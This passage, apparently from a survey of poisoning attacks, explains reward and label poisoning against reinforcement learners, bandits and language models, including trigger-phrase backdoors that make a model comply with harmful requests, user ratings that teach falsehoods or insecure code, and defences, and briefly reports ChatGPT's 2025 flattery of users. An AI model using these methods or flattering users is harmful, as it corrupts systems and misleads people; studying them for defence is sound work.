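A Walker2D policy trained with CQL on this data had a return of 3,430 in normal conditions. When the trigger appeared at every tenth step, the return fell to 452. BAFFLE, an earlier backdoor attack, reduced it only to 1,336 despite altering 10 per cent of the data. The attack's success depended heavily on which records it altered, as the same attack on a random 5 per cent left the return at 2,972.

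The attacker needs access first to the file and later to the robot's sensors or surroundings. They also have to keep applying the trigger frequently, because using it at every twentieth step instead of every tenth reduced the return only to 3,166. Poisoning more data can lower the policy's return even without the trigger, which engineers would be more likely to notice. With 10 per cent of the records altered, that return fell to 2,382.

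### When wrong rewards do little harm

Some offline algorithms learn good policies even when every reward is wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra et al., 2023) replaced all the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true values. The resulting policies often performed well. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, many outperformed the policy that collected the data, and a few outperformed policies trained on the true rewards.

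Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid in which the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. An episode's recording stops early if the agent touches the lava, whereas an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about anything beyond the end of a recording, so it favours behaviour that leads to long recordings. In this dataset, the longest recordings end at the key. The agent therefore learns to go there even if all the rewards are zero. Behavioural cloning fails on the same data because it copies the bad episodes along with the good ones.

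This protection requires an algorithm pessimistic enough to keep the agent within the situations and actions that the data cover. The data must also have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias, meaning that policies that stay within the data and score well on the false rewards also do well on the true ones. Medical records may have this bias if competent doctors made the decisions, and so may robot recordings if a person stepped in before each accident. More varied data may contain a better policy, but they can weaken the protection because they also contain more bad behaviour that can score well on false rewards.

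The protection varies greatly, as the last column of the table shows. Walker2D data from a single medium policy still produced a score of 68 with every sign reversed. The three training histories, which include data from early, poor policies, produced scores of 1 or less. The two mixtures of medium and expert recordings also led to very low scores, so data from competent policies are not always enough to provide protection. The tests used different algorithms on different datasets, so they don't show how much of the variation was due to each.

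Engineers can check how vulnerable their data is to changed rewards by training a policy with the sign of every reward reversed. Xu and colleagues show that if an algorithm reliably finds nearly the best policy the data supports, it finds nearly the worst when the rewards are reversed. If even that policy is acceptable, an attacker who can change only rewards has little to gain. If it is terrible, the engineers know that they depend on accurate rewards.

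The protection does not cover false states and actions. A pessimistic learner stays close to its data, including any data an attacker has planted, so Zhao and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the recorded ones. An attacker who can delete records could also reverse the bias, for example by cutting short successful episodes. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

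### The value of seeing the data first

The insider at the news site reads the log before changing it. Keeping the log secret would force them to commit to a plan in advance, such as turning a fixed share of B's non-clicks into clicks. How much this would help depends on the learning algorithm.

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of how much an attacker can gain by seeing the data first. In a simplified version, an algorithm receives the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses and answers "yes" if the number of heads is even. An attacker who sees the results can always get the answer they want by changing at most one. An attacker who must commit before the tosses can make heads slightly more or less likely, but the answer will still be "yes" about half the time.

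The algorithm can defend itself by using a random 100 of the 10,000 tosses. The attacker doesn't know which tosses it will pick, so a few well-chosen changes no longer control the answer. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that this works for every algorithm and a very broad range of corruptions. Take any algorithm that uses n records. Collect a larger sample of m records, let the attacker see and corrupt it, and run the algorithm on n of them chosen at random. If

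m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)

then seeing the sample gives the attacker almost no advantage. More precisely, for any test of the algorithm's output, the highest chance of passing that this attacker can achieve is within ε of what an attacker with the same kind of budget could achieve against the original algorithm by committing beforehand. The number d is how many different values the attacker could give a single record, counting its original value. For a click it is 2.

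Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness compared with taking a random subsample of a public one. However, the sample size in their bound is about half a trillion records for n = 100, ε = 0.1 and d = 2, before any constant factor. The true requirement may be much smaller, but some tasks do need a large increase. One is estimating how many different values a dataset draws on, when each is equally likely and there could be up to a million. If the attacker can delete some records but must choose which ones before seeing the sample, roughly a thousand records are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with roughly a million if the attacker sees the sample first. With only a thousand records, the estimate depends on a few repeated values, and an attacker who can see the repeats can delete them.

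Blanc and colleagues had already shown that both attackers have about the same power against algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages, even without subsampling. The news site's comparison of click rates is such an algorithm. With 9,000 showings of A and 1,000 of B, an insider who reads the log needs 41 changes on a typical day. An insider who commits beforehand must allow for chance variation in the clicks, and would need about 60 changes to succeed on 39 days out of 40. Keeping the log secret therefore raises the number of changes needed by about half, but doesn't prevent the attack.

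Subsampling doesn't prevent harm either, because the theorem only shows that two attackers are equivalent, and both can do harm. Unlike a certified defence, subsampling doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance for a given amount of corruption.

The theorem also assumes that the original records are independent draws from one distribution. The nightly log may nearly satisfy this assumption, because the site follows one policy all day and one reader's click has little to do with the next reader's. The steps in a robot's trajectory violate it, since each state depends on the previous state and action. Engineers could treat a whole episode as one record if a fixed policy collected all the episodes and each began afresh. But an episode of a thousand steps can be altered in a vast number of ways, so ln d would be large, and n would count episodes instead of steps. Treating episodes as records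 would still not work for the training histories in the table, because the policy that collected each episode had learned from the earlier ones.

An attacker present during such training can also react to what the learner does. Blanc and colleagues point out that reacting to the learner is a different kind of adaptivity from seeing a sample before corrupting it, and the equivalence does not cover it.

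## Assessing an attacker who reacts while the system learns

When a system learns online, an attacker can see each choice the system makes, time changes to do the most damage, and influence which data the system gathers next. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites the chatbot Tay as a real case. Soon after Tay's release, a group of Twitter users taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks, and they could read each of its replies before choosing what to send next.

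A false reward has a longer-lasting effect when it influences which data the system collects later. In a fixed dataset, the records that the attacker leaves alone still help offset the false ones. But if false rewards lead a live news site to underrate article A, the site shows A less often and gathers less of the evidence that would correct the mistake.

An attacker's early changes often do the most damage. Some bandit algorithms try each action in turn and drop any that falls clearly behind. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that an attacker can get the best action dropped by corrupting a small number of rewards at the start. The algorithm never tries that action again, so later rewards cannot correct the error.

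In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied attacks on classifiers that learn from a stream of labelled examples. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance, so it could exploit the order of the data without reacting to the learner. These attacks still did much more damage than attacks that ignored the order. Classifiers whose learning rate fell quickly were especially vulnerable because early examples had the most influence on them. Attacks were also easier when only the final classifier had to perform badly than when every version along the way did.

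### How large a false reward must be

Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who can read a Q-learning agent's whole table of values. The attacker may change the reward after every move, by at most Δ in either direction. In a non-adaptive attack, each change depends only on the agent's state, its action and the state it reaches. In an adaptive attack, it also depends on the table's current values.

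Their main example is a row of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts next to the goal and can move left or right. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of −0.1. An agent that moves left from the leftmost square hits a wall and stays there. With γ at 0.9, the best policy is to move right from every square. The attacker wants the agent to move left from the leftmost square and right from the others.

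Moving right is worth 1 from the square next to the goal. From the square before that it is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, and from the two squares further left it is worth 0.62 and 0.458. An agent in the leftmost square that bumps into the wall once and then heads for the goal gets −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.458 = 0.3122. Moving right from that square is therefore worth 0.1458 more than bumping into the wall, and the attacker has to reverse this gap.

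Suppose the attacker adds Δ to every reward for ever. The value of every action then rises by

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

which is 10Δ here. Zhang and colleagues prove that no sequence of changes can shift a value further than this in the long run. At best, then, the attacker raises the value of moving left by 10Δ and lowers the value of moving right by 10Δ. If 20Δ is less than 0.1458, which means that Δ is below about 0.0073, the agent will eventually prefer to move right from the leftmost square whatever the attacker does. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action and that its learning rate shrinks suitably. It sets no limit on the damage before the agent settles down.

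There is also a size of change that is always enough. The attacker picks a new value for each action, higher than the true one by Δ/(1 + γ) for wanted actions and lower by the same amount for unwanted ones. The attacker then works out which rewards would produce these values, and none of them differs from the true reward by more than Δ. In the leftmost square, the wanted action comes out ahead if

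2Δ / (1 + γ) > 0.1458

so Δ must be greater than about 0.139. With Δ at 0.14, for example, bumping into the wall gives a reward of about 0.04 instead of −0.1, and moving right from the leftmost square costs 0.24 instead of 0.1. This attack is non-adaptive, because the false rewards never depend on the table. (Zhang and colleagues give the two limits as 0.0069 and 0.132, which are the results if the last move also costs 0.1.)

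The theory doesn't settle whether an attack can succeed when Δ is between the two limits. In simulations, attacks with Δ = 0.1 succeeded. The safe limit is much lower for a more far-sighted agent, because small changes add up over more future steps. With γ = 0.99, the safe limit falls to about 0.0005, while the upper limit falls only to about 0.106.

### Leading the agent to the target

The non-adaptive attack is slow because the changes that matter most take effect only in the leftmost square. The agent starts at the other end and prefers to move away from it. The fast adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues designed first leads the agent to the wall. The attacker:

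1. lists the squares where the agent should have a particular action, from the furthest from the start to the nearest;
2. works out the shortest route to the first square on the list;
3. checks, after each move, what Q-learning is about to write in the table, and changes the reward just enough to rank moves along the route above the alternatives;
4. does the same for the wanted action once the agent is in the listed square;
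5. goes on to the next square on the list, without disturbing the actions already taught; and
6. corrects any later update that would undo the result.

For an unwanted move a in square s, the change in step 3 is

δ = [ Q(s, wanted move) − m − Q′(s, a) ] / η

or zero if this is positive. Q′(s, a) is the entry that the update would write without interference, η is the learning rate and m is a small margin.

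Suppose the table is all zeros, η is 0.9, m is 0.009 and the agent's first move is right, into the goal. The update would set the value of moving right to 0.9. The attacker subtracts 1.01 from the reward, so the update sets it to −0.009, and moving left, still at 0, now ranks first. In the next episode, the agent moves left unless it explores. The reward for that move is −0.1, which would push its value below −0.009, so the attacker adds 0.1 to keep it at 0.

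The order of the list matters because, if the attacker first taught the agent to move right from the second square, the agent would turn back there and rarely reach the leftmost square.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that explored on one step in ten, and counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which its policy differed from the target. The count was 9,430 for the non-adaptive attack with Δ at 0.2, and about 30 for the fast adaptive attack with Δ at 1. The adaptive attack had the advantage of a larger Δ, but the best non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly when Δ increased. With Δ at 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones.

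The attacker was also trained by reinforcement learning, with the agent's table as part of its state and the change in reward as its action. Trained from scratch, it never taught the agent all the target actions in longer rows or a 10 by 10 grid. When training started from the fast adaptive attack, it improved on that attack, needing 13 steps in the row of five squares and cutting the time in one of the grid tasks from about 1,000 steps to 500.

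### How much time adapting saves

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can succeed in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while non-adaptive attacks need exponentially many. The exponential growth comes from how the agent explores. An agent that prefers to move right and explores one step in ten, choosing between two moves at random, moves left with a probability of only 0.05. To get from the start to the leftmost square, it has to drift three squares against its preference. This takes about 8,000 steps on average, close to the 9,430 in the simulation. Each extra square multiplies the number of steps by about 19, so a row of twelve squares would take about seven trillion.

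A non-adaptive attacker could avoid the wait by adding a fixed reward for every move to the left, which would soon bring the agent to the wall. But this would also leave the agent moving left everywhere, and the attacker wants it to move right from the other squares. An adaptive attacker can reward moves to the left on the way to the wall and discourage them later.

The bound is polynomial only if the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states. In the proof, each additional target state multiplies part of the bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate, a factor of 20 here. The bound is pessimistic, since in rows of three to twelve squares the time the attack needed grew only in proportion to the length. The attacker must also be able to make changes large enough that the attack never hits the limit. In the row of five squares,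 this took a Δ of about 1, roughly seven times what the non-adaptive attack needs.

Better exploration would remove most of the difference. With a bonus for rarely tried actions, the agent would seek out the far end of the row instead of waiting for a lucky run of random moves. Some algorithms of this kind explore in time polynomial in the number of states, and a non-adaptive attacker would have to wait no longer than that. The agent would be no safer, because it would also learn the false rewards sooner. An adaptive attack might still be faster, but a defender could no longer count on non-adaptive attacks being impractically slow.

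### A news site that updates after every visit

Upper confidence bound (UCB) is a standard bandit algorithm that explores with such a bonus. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how little effort it takes to attack UCB. Suppose again that the news site scores each visit by the share of the article that the visitor reads, with true averages of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. The site now updates after every visit, and the insider can change each score before it reaches the algorithm. Jun and colleagues note that large sites often choose articles, collect responses and update the policy in separate systems, so an insider could change the scores at several points.

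At visit t, UCB shows the article with the highest value of

average score + 3σ √(ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the site has shown the article, and σ measures how noisy the scores are. A σ of 0.5 is large enough for any scores between 0 and 1.

Each time the site shows A, the insider lowers the score by 0.4 on average. A's average becomes 0.4, which is 0.1 below B's. The site soon shows B on almost every visit, so B's bonus is close to zero. It returns to A only while A's bonus is greater than 0.1:

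1.5 √(ln T / n) > 0.1, which means n < 225 ln T

For a million visits, ln T is 13.8, so the site shows A about 3,100 times. The insider therefore changes about 3,100 scores by 0.4 each, for a total change of about 1,240. The site shows the worse article on the other 997,000 visits, and its regret is almost 300,000.

The number of changes the insider must make grows logarithmically because UCB limits how often it tries an article that looks inferior, and the insider has to act only on those occasions. Over ten million visits, 225 ln T is about 3,600, only about 500 more changes than over one million. An insider who raised B's scores instead would have to do so on almost every visit, so the number of changes would grow in proportion to T.

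The insider needs fewer changes if each one is larger. If the insider cuts all of A's scores to 0, A trails B by 0.5 and the site shows it only about 125 times. The total change to the scores falls to about 100, although a run of zeros is easier to notice. If the site counts clicks instead, with rates of 12 per cent for A and 8 per cent for B, the insider can erase every click on A. The site then shows A about 4,900 times, and the insider erases about 580 clicks.

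If scores had no lower limit, a single score of about −5.1 would keep A off the page for all million visits. Jun and colleagues show that when rewards are unbounded, an attacker who knows T in advance can keep the total change to the rewards on the order of √(log T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes an attack whose total change grows at the same rate, and proves a lower bound close to that rate.

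These calculations assume that the insider knows both averages. An insider who doesn't can estimate them from the scores so far, and lower A's scores a little further to allow for error. More importantly, the calculations assume that the insider can change every score A receives. The user with fifty accounts could spoil only about one in 200 of A's scores, and other readers would keep its average close to 0.8. The logarithmic result is therefore a warning about people who can tamper with the whole flow of rewards, and we can infer little from it about ordinary visitors.

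### When the attacker has to commit first

Lykouris and colleagues base a defence on random choice, much like random subsampling of a fixed file. Their attacker knows the probability of each choice but has to commit to an attack before seeing the choice. Suppose the attacker can spoil the scores on 1,000 of a million visits. The site runs two copies of an algorithm that drops inferior articles. A fast copy makes most of the choices, and a slow copy takes over at random on one visit in 1,000. On average, only one spoiled score reaches the slow copy, so its conclusions are reliable. Whenever the slow copy drops an article, the fast copy drops it too. If this leaves the fast copy with no articles, the site shows one that the slow copy has kept. When the site doesn't know how many scores the attacker can spoil, it can run about 20 copies, each making half as many choices as the one before.

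With K articles and a budget of C, the site's regret under this method can rise to about KC times its normal level. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an algorithm that instead adds about KC to the normal regret. The algorithm never drops an article permanently. It works in periods of increasing length and uses only the scores from the previous period, so a false score soon loses its influence.

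These defences fail against an attacker who moves second, after seeing the system's choice. Once the insider has tricked the fast copy into dropping A, A appears only when the slow copy is choosing, so the insider knows which scores to spoil. Liu and Shroff found that an attacker who moves second can defeat every bandit algorithm whose regret normally grows logarithmically, while changing the scores by a total amount that also grows logarithmically. They attribute the difference between their result and that of Lykouris and colleagues to the order of moves.

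This attacker has the same advantage as a rushing adversary in secure computation, but the usual remedy, a commitment, doesn't work here. A news site can't hide its choice of article until the reader has responded, because the reader has to see the article. But it could hide the choice from an insider who handles only the scores, for instance by encrypting the article's name.

An attacker may need a smaller budget to attack an algorithm that performs better in normal conditions. Wang and colleagues state that if an algorithm has regret R without an attack, an attacker who moves second can make its regret grow in proportion to T with a budget of the order of R. They also show that a site can protect itself if it knows a limit C on the total change. The site shows the articles in turn. After n showings of each, it allows for an extra error of C/n in every average, because an attacker can't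 have shifted the average by more than that. It drops an article only when the article's average is below another's by more than these errors and chance could explain.

With C at 1,240, as in the attack on UCB, and a 5 per cent risk of error, the site would drop B after showing each article about 16,000 times. Its regret would be about 4,800 instead of almost 300,000. If nobody attacked, its regret would be about 3,400, compared with about 240 if it had set C to zero. If the attacker exceeds C, the guarantee no longer holds.

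A site that doesn't know C gets a weaker guarantee. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for this case guarantees regret of about √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms. When C is 1,240, C² is more than a million, so the guarantee is useless. If the attacker has to commit first, known algorithms can limit the extra regret to a multiple of C instead of C². *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) examines an attacker who moves second against systems that predict rewards from each action's features, both when C is known and when it is unknown.

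### Changing what actions do

Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, consider an attacker who can't change the rewards but can replace the system's chosen action with another. At the news site, the attacker could swap in a third, very dull article whenever the site chooses A, and the site would record the dull article's scores as A's. Liu and Lai show that such an attacker can make UCB favor a target action at logarithmic cost, even without knowing the average rewards. If A and B were the only articles, the attack wouldn't work, because showing B in A's place would only make the two look equally good.

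When there are several states, an attacker can also change the transition dynamics, which are the probabilities that an action leads to each possible next state. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that manages a warehouse's stock. Supply and demand determine how stock levels change, so a competitor could alter the dynamics by placing fake orders. Likewise, if a chatbot's state is the conversation so far, users change the next state with each message.

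In the row of five squares, an attacker might make the agent slip when it tries to move right from the leftmost square. This alone would not make the agent prefer moving left into the wall, because even if it slipped nine times out of ten, moving right would still offer some chance of progress and moving left would offer none. The agent would come to prefer the wall only if bumping into it led somewhere good, for instance if it put the agent next to the goal three times in ten. An attacker who can make the floor slippery may not be able to arrange that.

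Rakhsha and colleagues show that an attacker who can make changes of any size can always install a target policy by changing the rewards, but not always by changing the dynamics. In a problem with a single state, for example, every action leads back to that state, so there are no dynamics to change. The best attack on dynamics is also harder to calculate because changing the dynamics, unlike changing the rewards, affects how much time the agent spends in each state under a given policy.

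*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends this work. It lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together, and it covers agents that discount later rewards, including Q-learning agents. In its experiments, combined attacks achieved the same goal with less manipulation.

### Attacking an unknown learner

Zhang and colleagues' attacker needs to read the agent's table, which few outsiders could do. Rakhsha and colleagues instead assume that the attacker knows the true environment but not the learning algorithm. The attacker designs a false environment in which the target policy is the best by some margin, then responds to each of the agent's actions as that environment would. The agent loses reward there whenever it departs from the target policy, so an agent whose regret grows more slowly than T can't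 depart often, whatever algorithm it uses. The attack relies on the agent learning well, so improving the agent's exploration would not stop the attack.

Liu and Shroff apply a similar idea to bandits without assuming that the attacker knows the average rewards. The insider at the news site would record the true scores and use them to estimate the gap between A and B. Each time the site showed A, the insider would lower its score by the estimated gap plus an allowance for error. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, this general attack worked on three algorithms. Against UCB, it changed the scores by a much larger total than the attack Jun and colleagues designed for that algorithm, so hiding the algorithm can force an attacker to make larger changes without preventing the attack.

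Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker doesn't know the agent's learning algorithm or how the environment works. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the penalty is proportional to the distance from the target action. The attacker only has to store the target policy and watch the agent. In their simulated tests, which included driving a car up a hill and making a two-legged robot run, the agents learned to act much as the attacker wanted.

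The total change to the rewards depends on how often the agent departs from the target. If it does so on 5 per cent of a million steps, and the largest penalty is 1, the total is at most 50,000. The attacker also has to guess how large the penalty should be. In the row of five squares, an agent that follows the target in the leftmost square bumps into the wall for ever, which is worth −1, while moving right is worth 0.458. The penalty for moving right must therefore be more than 1.458. The non-adaptive attack with a Δ of 0.14 needs much smaller changes because it also raises the reward for bumping into the wall, but the attacker has to add that reward every time the agent does so, whereas a penalty requires no change while the agent follows the target.

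## Assessing language models trained on ratings or on strangers' computation

Few outsiders can alter a language model's rewards one step at a time. They are more likely to influence its training through data that developers collect from others, such as preference labels from contractors, ratings from users, or answers generated on borrowed computers. How much an attacker can see and respond to depends on the source. An attacker who supplies preference labels for a fixed file finishes before training begins, one who submits ratings as a user can try again after each release, and one who controls a machine used in training can follow every update.

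### Flipped labels in a fixed file

The simplest attack on DPO is to swap which answer is marked as preferred in some of the pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out which pairs an attacker should swap. They studied a simplified model that represents each answer as a fixed list of numbers, called features, and learns only a weight for each one.

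Let v be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let p be the probability, according to the current model, that a rater would prefer the marked answer. The pair contributes −β(1 − p)v to the gradient. If the attacker flips the label, it contributes βpv instead, so the flip changes the gradient by

βpv + β(1 − p)v = βv

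The effect of a flip does not depend on the probability p, so the attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts, without knowing how training will change the model.

Training settles where the gradient contributions of all the pairs sum to zero. To make it settle at a target policy, the attacker needs flips that cancel the clean data's gradient at that policy. In this model no feature vector is longer than 1, so v is at most 2 and one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. If β is 0.1 and the clean data's gradient has size 3, the attacker needs at least 15 flips, and more if their effects point in different directions. A defender can use such bounds to show that a given number of flips cannot install a particular policy.

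Finding the smallest set of label flips is computationally hard in general, but a simple search can do well. Yang and colleagues tested one on 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and in about a ten-thousandth of a second it found the seven flips that led to the target policy. However, they had created the target by flipping those seven labels, so they knew a solution existed. The test doesn't show that an attacker could reach whatever harmful policy they chose. In a full-sized language model, the features also change during training, so an attacker can only estimate what each flip will do.

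An attacker can also reduce the number of labels they flip when the developers train a separate reward model on the labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that starts from a malicious set of flips and finds a smaller set that produces the same reward function.

The formula for DPO also suggests a defence. The size of βv is the same whichever answer the label favours, so a defender can calculate it from a file that may already contain flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing or giving less weight to the K pairs for which this size is largest, where K is the most flips the defender expects. The method selects the pairs that could do the most damage without identifying which were flipped, so it also removes or reduces the weight of many honest pairs.

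Trimming has a drawback even if nobody attacks, because the pairs with the largest values are those whose answers differ most, and the model may have had much to learn from them. In the worst case, the general bound that Yang and colleagues prove is no better than the limit on what K flips could do without any defence. Trimming helps most when the attacker has concentrated on high-impact pairs and the model can learn much the same from the remaining pairs as from the full set.

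### Direct training compared with a reward model

Label flips do more damage when developers use DPO than when they train a reward model and then run PPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with a backdoor. The attacker added a trigger phrase to the prompts in some preference pairs and swapped the labels so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred. The attacker wanted the model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger appeared.

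With DPO, poisoning 1.5 per cent of the pairs made a 1.7-billion-parameter model comply with 92.8 per cent of triggered requests, and poisoning 2 per cent made it comply with all of them. With a reward model and PPO, poisoning 5 per cent of the pairs had almost no effect. A likely reason is that DPO raises the probability of a harmful answer in the training data even if the model would never have written it. PPO rewards only answers that the model writes itself, so if the model always refuses, there is no harmful answer for the corrupted reward model to reward.

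An attacker can overcome this by poisoning an earlier stage. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model to imitate example answers. Sanderson and colleagues replaced refusals with harmful answers in about 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent). The fine-tuned model then complied with over 90 per cent of triggered requests. Preference training on clean data reduced this rate almost to zero, so the backdoor seemed to be gone. But when they also poisoned 5 per cent of the reward model's pairs, the backdoor returned after PPO in the larger models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, though not in the smallest model.

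Under DPO, the effects of the two kinds of poisoning added up. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusals and 1 per cent of the preference pairs was enough for full compliance. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as 1.5 per cent poisoning in total and describe it as better than poisoning 1.5 per cent of the pairs alone. The two percentages refer to different datasets, though, and 0.5 per cent of the refusals is only about 22 examples. Defenders and attackers with limited access should both consider the number of poisoned records.

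These results mean engineers can't show that a model is safe by testing each stage separately. A contractor who supplies fine-tuning examples may look harmless until someone else corrupts the preference labels. An extra stage helped the defender when Sanderson and colleagues ran clean DPO between fine-tuning and PPO. This suppressed the early backdoor so well that a poisoned reward model could not restore it.

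### Number or share?

If an attack needs to falsify 2 per cent of the data, it takes 200 false records in a dataset of 10,000 and 20,000 in a dataset of a million. If it needs a fixed number of false records, a larger dataset offers no extra protection.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, the number of poisoned documents mattered rather than their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents teaching them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but 250 worked on every size of model, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016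 per cent of the training text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned models on example answers, but they did not test preference training.

In the simplified model of DPO, the clean data's push away from the attacker's target is a sum over all the pairs, so doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles both the push and the number of flips needed to cancel it. This applies when the attacker wants to change answers that the clean pairs also teach. A backdoor depends on a trigger that never appears in the clean pairs, so adding more clean pairs does little to oppose it. The fixed number is therefore more likely to carry over to backdoors and obscure topics than to a model's everyday behaviour.

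Sanderson and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pairs but not the size of the dataset, so their results can't show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned pairs or their number. Some evidence comes from an experiment on user ratings, in which 100 poisoned examples still had a large effect when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

### What a user can teach with a rating

That experiment comes from *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that developers periodically retrain on users' ratings. The attacker is an ordinary user who can choose prompts and rate answers but can't write or edit an answer. To teach the model a falsehood, the user must first get the model to state it.

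The user writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to give the false answer, then rates that answer up and the true one down. If the model never gives the false answer, the user has nothing to reward, and if it always does, it learns very little from the rating. The user also relies on the model generalizing from these contrived prompts to plain questions about the same subject.

Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. Most of their tests used 2,000 rated examples, 10 per cent of them from the attacker. To measure how much effect the ratings could have, they first gave the attacker privileged access to put false answers straight into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93 per cent of answers to open questions.

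Ordinary users achieved less:

| What the user tried to teach | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal is real | Rose from 5 to between 51 and 65 per cent | No lasting effect with up to 5,000 examples |
| False financial news | Rose from 34 to 81 per cent | No lasting effect with up to 5,000 examples |
| An insecure way of writing code | 53 per cent | 60 per cent |

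The higher figure for the fictional animal came from prompts that also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. On open questions, the model reverted to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 40 per cent of the ratings were false. It stated the falsehood 16 per cent of the time in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, but half of those came from the attacker, and anyone who supplied that large a share of the ratings would be conspicuous.

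The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared when the model was writing freely. The code switched off the check that a website is what it claims to be, a shortcut programmers sometimes take. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than accept a new fact that conflicts with its knowledge. Defenders should therefore worry more about users promoting a model's existing bad habits than about users inventing animals.

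Diluting poisoned examples with ordinary ones may give little protection. In the false news experiment, with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent before training. The ordinary ratings were on general subjects, so few of them would have corrected this. Scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

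The attack was much weaker under DPO than under KTO. With DPO, the model chose the falsehood about 11 per cent of the time on multiple choice and stated it in 5 per cent of open answers. The training method therefore seems to matter a great deal, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO and KTO results comparable. They also assembled the attacker's ratings from prepared true and false answers instead of collecting them in live conversations. In separate checks, the prompts did produce the false answer often enough, in 43 per cent of attempts with GPT-5 and 68 per cent with the main model they attacked. Both models they trained had about 7 billion parameters, and they used none of the filters that a company might apply to ratings.

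### A user who obeys every rule

Submitting an insincere rating is what cryptographers call input substitution, which even a maliciously secure protocol permits. The user enters a prompt and a rating through the normal interface, and no instruction requires the rating to be sincere.

The user has less freedom than a hospital that invents patients, because the model writes the answers. But the user sees each answer before rating it, an advantage shared by the user with fifty accounts on the news site. Periodic retraining also makes the attack adaptive, because after each release the user can ask the plain question, check whether the attack has worked, and change the prompts for the next round.

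*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors, lists false thumbs-up ratings as one way to poison a model without access to a company's internal systems. An attacker can gradually shift the model's behaviour by giving these ratings to subtly biased answers.

OpenAI disclosed that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping this tendency in check. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Nobody had attacked the system, but the episode shows that ratings can have enough influence on a large commercial product to help change how it treats all its users.

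### A new version every five hours

Some developers now train models on what users do as well as on the ratings they give. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains Composer, its programming model. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses to it into rewards, updates the model, and runs a set of tests. If the new version passes, it replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours.

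This is batched training with very short rounds. An attacker could see the results of an attempt on Composer four or five times a day, whereas with another model they might have to wait months for the next release. The frequent updates have a commercial purpose. In a test on live users, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

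Each round uses billions of tokens, and Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are noisy enough to require large batches. One user's behaviour should therefore have little effect on how the model handles common tasks. It could have more effect on how the model uses a programming library that hardly anyone else uses, for the same reason that general ratings failed to correct the false headline.

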